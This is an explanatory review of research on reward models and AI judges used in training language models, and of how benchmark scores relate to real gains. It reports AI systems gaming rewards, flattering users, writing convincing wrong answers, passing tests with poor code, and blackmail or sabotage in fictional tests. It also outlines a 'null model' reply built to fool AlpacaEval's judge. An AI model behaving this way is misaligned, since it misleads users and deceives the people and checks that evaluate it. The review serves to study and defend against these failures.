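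A reward model's mistake about a response has little effect if the policy almost never writes that response. Overrating a bad response also does little harm if its score stays below the average, because training still makes the response less likely.

Some reward model errors can even help training. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 but a probability of only 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.64, so the upward push is about 0.29 on the mediocre response and 0.0016 on the best one, a ratio of about 175. The policy can then keep favouring the mediocre response for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, a benchmark would count that as an error, but training would push up only the best response.

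Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the standard of true quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement was below 0.4 for all four language models and sometimes negative. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Ignoring probably harmless mistakes usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4. The trends were similar when the researchers used a GPT model instead of ArmoRM to judge the language models.

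Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, Qwen3-14B and the specialised RRM-32B. The judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

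Lai and colleagues think RRM-32B often chose the right reply for the wrong reasons. They give the example of someone who says a presentation went terribly and gets two replies, a kind one with bullet points and a clinical one without. A judge that picks the kind reply because of its bullet points is marked correct on the benchmark, but training with that judge would teach the policy to write bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

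Across the few judges in the study, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's later performance. A stricter score, which required both a correct verdict and sound reasons, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. However, the team had trained several of these judges to give sound reasons, and a judge's stated reasons may differ from what determined its verdict.

### Does a more specific benchmark help?

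A benchmark may predict training results better if it covers the same task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained one policy with each of 17 reward models and measured the policies' cultural awareness. Scores on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark.

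*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can recognise what a particular user wants. Each question has two generally good responses, but only one meets criteria based on that user's needs. The best model in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 75.9% in its best category.

Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and results was 0.26 when the models chose among 16 responses (best-of-n) and 0.37 when they were used to train a small policy with reinforcement learning. Two older personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

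With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by pointing out that each accuracy figure comes from roughly 1,000 pairs per category. This makes the individual accuracies precise, but the correlation still has only six data points, one per model.

Most of the mismatch comes from one of the six reward models, the smallest InternLM2 model, with 1.8 billion parameters. It was the least accurate, at about 54%, yet it trained the second-best policy. Without it, the correlation for reinforcement learning would be 0.9. The result could be a fluke or a sign that the benchmark misses something important, and finding out would require testing more reward models.

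All six reward models improved on the starting policy when used for best-of-n sampling, but two produced a worse policy than they started with when used for reinforcement learning. One of these two, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, produced the worst policy of the six, while the 7-billion-parameter version produced the best. Frick and colleagues also found that the smaller version trained a better policy than the larger one. Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which may have made reward hacking worse than it would be in practice.

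Larger reward models sometimes help. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that the largest reward model it tested, with 72 billion parameters, produced the best results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to difficult user questions. When the reward model had 7 billion parameters, the model being trained tended to earn higher rewards by writing longer responses. But reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always produce better Arena-Hard results.

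### Win rates under an AI judge

Developers often use AlpacaEval to check whether training has improved a policy. The policy answers 805 instructions, and an AI judge compares each answer with one from a reference model to calculate a win rate. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo was both the original judge and the reference model.

Length alone can change this score greatly. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer more briefly or in more detail, and its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression with separate terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They set the length term to zero, much as Lee and colleagues did for summaries. This narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6% and raised the rank correlation with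 Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

But the correction adjusts only for length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives every instruction the same reply, which answers none of them. The reply imitates the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the prompt appears to contain a different comparison. The null model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, although the researchers designed the reply without using the benchmark's instructions.

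This was a deliberate attack on a judge that is now old, and anyone who read the reply would spot it at once. It shows that a high correlation with human votes across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that a particular model's score is meaningful, though it doesn't suggest that ordinary models with high win rates are cheating. A model can also learn to exploit such weaknesses in training without anyone planning an attack, as Zhao and colleagues' policy did when it earned rewards with the word "Solution".

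### When the same judge trains and evaluates

If the judge that supplied the rewards also evaluates the policy, its mistakes count as improvements. With the judge whose score was quality plus half the length, choosing the best of 16 responses raised quality by 1.58 and length by 0.79. The measured gain is 1.97 with the same judge, 1.78 with a judge that has half the bias, and 1.58, the true gain, with an unbiased judge. Changing the judge helps only to the extent that the new judge doesn't share the original judge's mistakes.

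Related models may share some mistakes. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked text from their own base model, or from its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did. This remained true among reward models trained on the same data.

Similar overlaps can affect the benchmarks. In the study by Lai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. When tested as a judge, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of unsound reasons of any model, between 1.6% and 5.6%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in every pair of Personalized RewardBench and was also the most accurate model on that benchmark. Both models may be excellent judges, but these results don't show whether familiarity with their own writing helped them.

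Few experiments change only the evaluating judge. In those by Zhou and by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the policies also misled judges that weren't used in training. A judge from another company is therefore a useful but not fully independent check.

Tests with checkable answers give stronger evidence of whether a model has improved. Lai and colleagues tested their policies on benchmarks with and without such answers. The table compares the starting policy with policies trained using three of their judges. They trained one judge to give correct verdicts and the other two to give sound reasons as well.

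| Policy | Arena-Hard (AI judge) | WildBench (AI judge) | AIME 2025 (checked) | LiveCodeBench (checked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 | 50.8 |
| 8B judge, verdicts only | 53.1 | 84.3 | 58.3 | 47.4 |
| 8B judge, verdicts and reasons | 59.5 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 51.5 |
| 14B judge, verdicts and reasons | 60.2 | 92.6 | 67.2 | 49.4 |

When the judge was trained on verdicts alone, the policy's Arena-Hard score doubled, while its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by more than nine points. Even the best policy didn't improve in mathematics or code. The training prompts came from general conversations, and the policy may have become better at those, so the results don't prove reward hacking. But a developer who looked only at the AI-judged scores would have missed the decline in mathematics.

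### Why AI judges can still rank models well

AI judges often rank models much as people do, even though they disagree with people on many individual responses. Frick and colleagues compared several judges with the 16,038 human votes in their benchmark. With one set of instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 67.3% of individual votes, excluding ties, but its ranking of the 20 models had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of votes, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.96.

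Averaging explains most of the difference. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 60% of comparisons, and a judge matches each human vote 67% of the time, whichever model won. The judge then prefers A in 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.33 = 53.4% of comparisons. A single verdict is weak evidence of which model is better, but after 1,600 comparisons the judge would put A first about 99.7% of the time. Human votes are noisy too, so even a good judge couldn't match all of them.

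Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. If B's style gains it an extra five percentage points with the judge, A's expected win rate falls to 48.4%. After 1,600 comparisons, the judge would rank the worse model first about 90% of the time, and more comparisons would make that error more likely. The close match with human rankings suggests that biases of this size were uncommon among those 20 models. But developers had not trained those models to score well with these judges, whereas a policy trained with AI feedback has had ample opportunity to learn what its judge overrates.

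Ranking models is also a different skill from guiding training. In the experiment with nine reward models, how well a reward model reproduced the human ranking of the 20 models had almost no correlation with how well the policy trained with it did on Chatbot Arena. During training, a reward model compares responses from a single policy, which are usually much more alike than responses from two different models, and each error can affect what the policy learns.

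## Do the gains reach people who use the models?

Votes on Chatbot Arena record which answer people prefer when they read it, but not whether it later proved useful. A more direct test would randomly assign users to one of two otherwise matching models, one trained on AI labels and one on human labels, and compare outcomes such as how often people had to ask again. Large companies routinely run this kind of experiment, called an A/B test.

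No public A/B test appears to isolate the effect of AI labels. A 2026 test covers a model trained partly on AI judges' scores, but that model differed from its predecessor in several ways. A 2025 test changed a single training signal, but that signal came from users.

### Two live tests

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained a model that answers searches on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Fixed rules and AI judges scored its responses during training. Human experts had calibrated the judges. One group of annotators scored answers without seeing the judges' reasoning, another group scored them with the reasoning visible, and senior experts settled the conflicts.

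The reward is the product of two numbers, B and U. U is a weighted average of scores for qualities such as conciseness. B covers basic requirements, such as not inventing facts, and uses a geometric mean, so one very low score sharply lowers B. Suppose an answer fully meets three of four requirements and completely fails the fourth. With a smoothing constant of 0.01, which keeps B above zero, B is (0.01/1.01)^(1/4), or about 0.32. The answer loses about two-thirds of its reward, whereas an ordinary average would reduce it by only a quarter.

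In a live test with real users, the new model raised the "valid consumption rate", a measure of engagement, by 1.03% and cut repeat searches by 2.81% compared with the existing system. Repeat searches are probably a better measure of usefulness, because someone with a good answer has less reason to search again, although a convincing wrong answer could have the same effect. Both changes are in the right direction, but the test doesn't separate the AI judges' contribution from that of the rules, the human calibration or reinforcement learning itself.

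Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a cleaner experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a response with a heart emoji, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in whether this prediction had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in the reward. The rest of the reward came from helpfulness and safety reward models trained on expert annotators' labels. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Compared with the version trained with a weight of 0, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts and the 0.3 version 28% more.

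Users give hearts to only about one response in a thousand. At that rate, a million responses would get about 1,000 hearts for the first version, 1,100 for the second and 1,280 for the third. The increase is real, but about 99.9% of responses got no reaction, and both heart-trained versions scored lower on the reward models for helpfulness and safety. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and Han and colleagues found that too much training on hearts led to repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

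Before anyone trained a policy with the heart predictor, its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. A score can therefore predict what users will do and still be easy to exploit once a policy is trained to maximize it.

Hearts have some connection with satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that new users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more often, so getting more hearts from them might not make them more likely to return.

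Some developers openly aim for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how one team improved its chat models in production, prioritizing engagement over utility. Before a release, the team has no data from live users yet, so it compares the new model with the old one using human testers, reward models and AI judges. A model built this way could do very well in an A/B test of engagement without leaving its users any better off.

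### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

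OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets before release, generally looked good. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

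According to OpenAI's early assessment, several changes combined to cause the problem. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each give the flattering answer an extra 0.3. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.2. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and a developer who tested the changes one at a time would miss this reversal. If β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the candid answer's odds by 7.4 with one change and the flattering answer's odds by 2.7 with both.

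This case counts against human approval as a standard of quality. OpenAI suspects that people's ratings made the model more agreeable, and people in the A/B test also approved of the result. A user who rates one reply at a time may enjoy flattery that would do harm over many conversations. OpenAI doesn't say whether the main reward signal came from human labels, AI labels or both, so we can't tell from this incident which kind resists sycophancy better. Either way, an A/B test of AI labels would need a better outcome measure than thumbs-up ratings.

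### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether human feedback can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. They trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged responses from before and after training, with three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

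| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong responses accepted before training | Wrong responses accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more responses after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong responses had become more convincing. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that the raters wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models' mistakes misled people far less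 often.

Raters tended to check a program with a few simple tests. Wen and colleagues imitated the raters by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, rather than using human judgements directly.

After the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for its question-answering experiments, which they reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models saw none of the passage, so they had no way to check the answers. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98%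 of the time.

They then repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. This time accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again left out the text that had been missing from the original passages. Accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done in their rerun of the original experiment. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn the task. The reward hacking may also have depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

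Wen and colleagues defend their choices in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They say that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that real raters often don't have time to check a long source. The second point is reasonable, and the judge in Kumar and colleagues' example also approved a false reply when it was not given the source. But a reward model that is never given the passage is a more extreme case than a person with three minutes to search it, and the original paper presented its methods as standard practice.

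Nobody has repeated the human part of the study with the corrected training, so it isn't clear whether people would still accept more wrong answers. The objections to the programming result are weaker. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

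The study now supports the conclusion that a model can learn to persuade when its evaluator can't check its answers, a narrower claim than the study's title suggests. Zhou's results suggest that this also applies to AI feedback, since the self-judging model's new mistakes fooled other AI judges too.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

Software offers an unusually clear comparison between an automatic score and practical use. A test suite can score code in seconds, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether others can read the code and build on it.

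METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Most had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in such projects. The changes came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers didn't know which changes AI had written.

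The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that an approval rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even allowing for their own inconsistency. Their reasons included poor style, damage elsewhere in the project and failure to fix the original problem.

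METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise a change after a review. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet. METR also found weak evidence that the gap was growing, but this depended heavily on which models it included. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now out of date.

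An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), estimated how much work the rejected code still needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 software tasks passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 attempts, and none was ready to use. The four that passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix one of these four, compared with 1.3 hours for the original human work. By this rough estimate, the model still saved about two-thirds of the time.

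Both studies use a test suite for scoring, so the gap is evidence about automated scoring in general, not AI labels in particular. AI judges might help close it, because they can assess readability and documentation, which are hard to check with tests. METR raises this possibility but doesn't evaluate it.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, combine tests with AI graders that apply maintainers' written criteria. In one task, a model has to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changed where the function sent warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

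In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%. Lu and colleagues used the graders to evaluate finished models, so their results don't show whether the graders would stay reliable if developers trained models to get high scores from them.

### Behaviour outside the training examples

Training can also improve a model's behaviour on a test without improving it much elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional situations in which a model could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases. The researchers compared several ways to reduce this rate by training on AI-written examples.

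| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with more ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

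For the first set of examples, an AI judge removed every response in which the model misbehaved, but the remaining examples helped surprisingly little. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF helped even less. The results improved greatly when the examples also explained why the model chose to behave well.

The last two rows look equally good on this test, but the researchers also ran automated audits that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall result. Released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which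 did not have that training.

The advice examples depended on AI feedback. Claude reviewed each draft answer against part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and then rewrote the answer. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. An AI model's criticism of a draft can therefore be very useful, even though having an AI judge keep or discard responses helped little in the first experiment.

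Principles also carried over when the training examples contained no conversations. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are encouraging for AI-generated training data, but they don't compare it with human data or measure outcomes for users. The audits also rely on automation, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes such evaluations as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". A model that does well in situations far from its training examples has passed a harder test, but its users may still encounter problems the audits don't cover.

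### What the success of popular models can show

Many people find Claude and other models trained partly on AI feedback useful. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that newer models appear to speed up software developers, whereas models from early 2025 slowed experienced ones down. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than its data suggest, because some developers declined to take part or left some of their work out of the study. These gaps also make the size of the benefit hard to estimate.

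Models trained with some AI feedback have become more helpful, which is good evidence that any damage from the feedback doesn't outweigh the benefits of the rest of their training. But it doesn't show that AI feedback caused the improvement, because developers also improved pretraining, used more verifiable rewards and gave models better tools.

Suppose a new model completes 10 more tasks in every 100 than the old one. AI feedback might account for 2 of those tasks and other changes for 8, or other changes might have added 13 while AI feedback took away 3. Users would see the same improvement either way, and so would researchers who compared only the two finished models.

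Developers' continued use of AI feedback is somewhat better evidence. Developers can compare methods privately, and they have a commercial reason to abandon one that makes their products worse. However, AI labels are so much cheaper that a company might reasonably accept slightly worse ones. Its private tests may also favour responses that please users in the short term, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. The public mostly sees models that passed those tests, so it learns little about the training methods that failed.

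A large company could run the missing experiment fairly easily. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 40,000 users for each version to detect a rise from 50% to 51% in the share who complete a task. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in 2025. It would be harder to pay for a second set of labels and to tell whether people had really completed their tasks.

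## Which defences against reward hacking work, and what do they cost?

A live test reveals reward hacking only after users have been exposed to its effects. Developers can try to prevent it earlier by correcting the reward score, limiting how far training optimises for that score, or helping the judge find mistakes.

### Length penalties and edits inside the reward model

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each character in a response:

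corrected score = original score − 0.001 · number of characters

Shinoda and colleagues compared this penalty with a regression that estimates how much of the score comes from length and subtracts that part. They also tested their own method, CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models). Using 500 examples, they found the neurons in the reward model whose activity most closely tracks each of five features, including length, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model scores a new response, they hold those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median activity, so the neurons no longer respond to the features.

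The table shows the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX on RM-Bench, where style favours the correct response in easy pairs and the wrong one in hard pairs.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

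The regression overcorrected, leaving FsfairX more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones, which means that the model had begun to favour plain responses. CIRM avoided this mainly by changing very little. On a second reward model, GRM, CIRM raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on hard pairs and lowered it by 0.5 on easy pairs. Accuracy on normal pairs, where the styles match, hardly changed under any method, so none made FsfairX much better at recognising a correct answer.

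The researchers then used each version of FsfairX to label data for training Llama 3 8B with DPO. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the resulting policy to the reference answers 49.7% of the time with no correction, 46.9% with the length penalty and 51.2% with CIRM. After AlpacaEval's adjustment for length, the figures were 37.8%, 44.0% and 39.5%, moving the length penalty from last to first. The right ranking depends on whether the text the penalty removed was useful, which neither score measures.

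Fein and colleagues remove a whole direction from the reward model's internal activity instead of editing single neurons. To find the direction for length, they average the activity for long correct answers and subtract the average for short correct answers to the same questions. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activity for a new response, the corrected activity is

h − (p · h) p

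This defence reduced length bias in both the older model that favoured long answers and the newer ones that penalised them. When five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce a reward model's agreement with mistaken users without losing useful behaviour, such as agreement with users who were right. The reward model seems to use the same internal signal for both.

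Liu and colleagues designed BIASREDUCER to correct several features at once. It edits only the reward model's last layer and chooses the edits for each new dataset by checking which features most affect the scores there. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, twice the gain from the better of two methods that retrain the model. Policies trained with one edited model became less wordy and less sycophantic, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality about the same.

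BIASREDUCER limits how much an edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary pairs, but its three main benchmarks contain only pairs in which style favours the worse response. A model that favoured plain responses too strongly could do well on all of them.

### Reweighting the training data

Many of these biases come from the preference data, so developers can also change how much each pair counts in training. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, then estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected its performance on RM-Bench.

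They did this by sampling many slightly altered versions of the trained model that still fitted the training data. Suppose the versions that do better on a particular training pair also tend to do better on RM-Bench's hard pairs. Giving that training pair more weight should then improve accuracy on hard pairs. The researchers set a target, which was to do worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones, and solved for the smallest change in weights that should produce it:

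weight of pair j = 1 + α · s(j)

Here s(j) is positive if the pair helps to reach the target and negative if it works against it, and α sets the strength of the correction. About 5% of the weights came out below zero. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They then trained the model again from the start, with these results averaged over five runs:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
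|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| One target for all subjects | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Separate target for each subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With one target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on easy ones. Part of that loss is intentional, because the original model got some easy pairs right only by preferring the richer style. If easy and hard pairs were equally common, overall accuracy would be about 65% both before and after the correction. If 60% were easy, it would fall from 69.5% to 66.8%. But training pushes a model toward responses that the reward model overrates, so mistakes on hard pairs probably do more harm than those on easy ones.

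The averages don't show a more serious side effect. Some RM-Bench prompts sound dangerous but deserve an answer, and accuracy on the easy pairs for these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal, and confirmed the link by experiment. The better response in such pairs is usually much longer, so correcting for length weakens what the reward model learns from them. Setting separate targets for each subject gave a better balance on RM-Bench but lowered RewardBench 2 scores more.

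RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so the gains might be smaller on other benchmarks. The method still takes few resources compared with collecting new data, and weights from the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on versions of Gemma with 2 and 27 billion parameters. But the corrected model scored 56.6% on hard pairs, well below the 70.1% that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model reached after training on 26 million curated pairs.

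### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting for one feature can push the policy towards another. They call this reward bias substitution. It can happen because features such as length and confidence are correlated with each other, and usually with quality.

Suppose a reward model gives half a point for each standard deviation of length and half a point for each standard deviation of confidence. Suppose also that both features are normally distributed and that longer responses tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.6. With β at 1, the best policy under the KL penalty raises average confidence by

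0.5 − 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.2

If the developer removes the reward for length, only the reward for confidence remains, unchanged at 0.5. The policy's confidence nevertheless rises more than twice as much as before, because training no longer favours longer, more cautious responses.

If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the starting policy's responses, confidence would rise by 0.5 with or without the correction. The effect of a correction therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A test on a fixed set of responses from other models can't detect this dependence.

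Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data but different starting policies. The correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, replaces one bias with another in a third, and removes something useful in the fourth. Any score computed from the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response. The tester can tell the cases apart by also examining what the policy writes after training with and without the correction, and by measuring features other than the one the developer meant to fix.

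To look for the effect in practice, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B using a Skywork-Reward-V2 model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence stated by the policy | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
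| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both. The shift towards confidence may not explain the whole loss of trivia accuracy. Confidence rose by only 4 points while trivia accuracy fell by 15, and a small model under strong pressure to be brief may lose accuracy in other ways.

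Lamparth and colleagues also retested the regression method for length on five reward models. Across all responses to a set of AlpacaEval prompts, the average correlation between length and reward fell in size from 0.316 to 0.037. However, best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and within each prompt the four newer reward models now favoured shorter responses. For three of them, this new correlation was stronger than the original one. With one reward model, the correction cut best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics by 3.6 points.

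A review of 30 published corrections found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve papers showed that the trained policy had improved but didn't report what happened to a stated set of other features. The review recommends testing each correction with at least two starting policies, using best-of-n or a short training run, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. This costs far more than running a benchmark on stored responses, and it still covers only the features that someone thought to measure.

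### Stopping before the policy goes too far

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model without changing the score. It relies on the starting model being acceptable and on the worst scoring errors being far from it. Developers still have to choose β, the penalty's weight, and they can't tell from the score when it is too low. The penalty also doesn't prevent substitution, which occurred in Lamparth and colleagues' length experiment even though they used a KL penalty throughout.

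Early stopping requires knowing when quality has peaked. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, stopping when accuracy on problems with known answers was highest could avoid the later collapse, but it didn't fix the weakness in the evaluator. On a task without known answers, the developer has only the reward, which doesn't show when quality peaks. A jump in KL divergence or a change in output length can reveal a crude failure, but a slow decline may cause neither.

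Even with true labels, a small decline is hard to detect. To detect a fall in accuracy from 75% to 73% by the usual statistical standards, a developer would need about 7,500 labelled answers from each checkpoint, or somewhat fewer if both checkpoints answered the same questions. Lamparth and colleagues cite a method that stops training according to a known limit on how wrong the reward can be. The developer then has to find that limit instead of the point where accuracy peaks.

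### Ensembles of judges

If judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out how much this helps. For J judges whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the average score is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. Four judges with uncorrelated errors count as four, but with a correlation of 0.5 they count as only 1.6. A hundred such judges count as just under two. The typical error of the average is then still about 70% of a single judge's error, however many more judges the developer adds.

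Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If five judges all overrate a response by 2 points, their scores look exactly as they would if the response were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using the scores alone can tell these cases apart. Finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as the result of a program that checks the answer.

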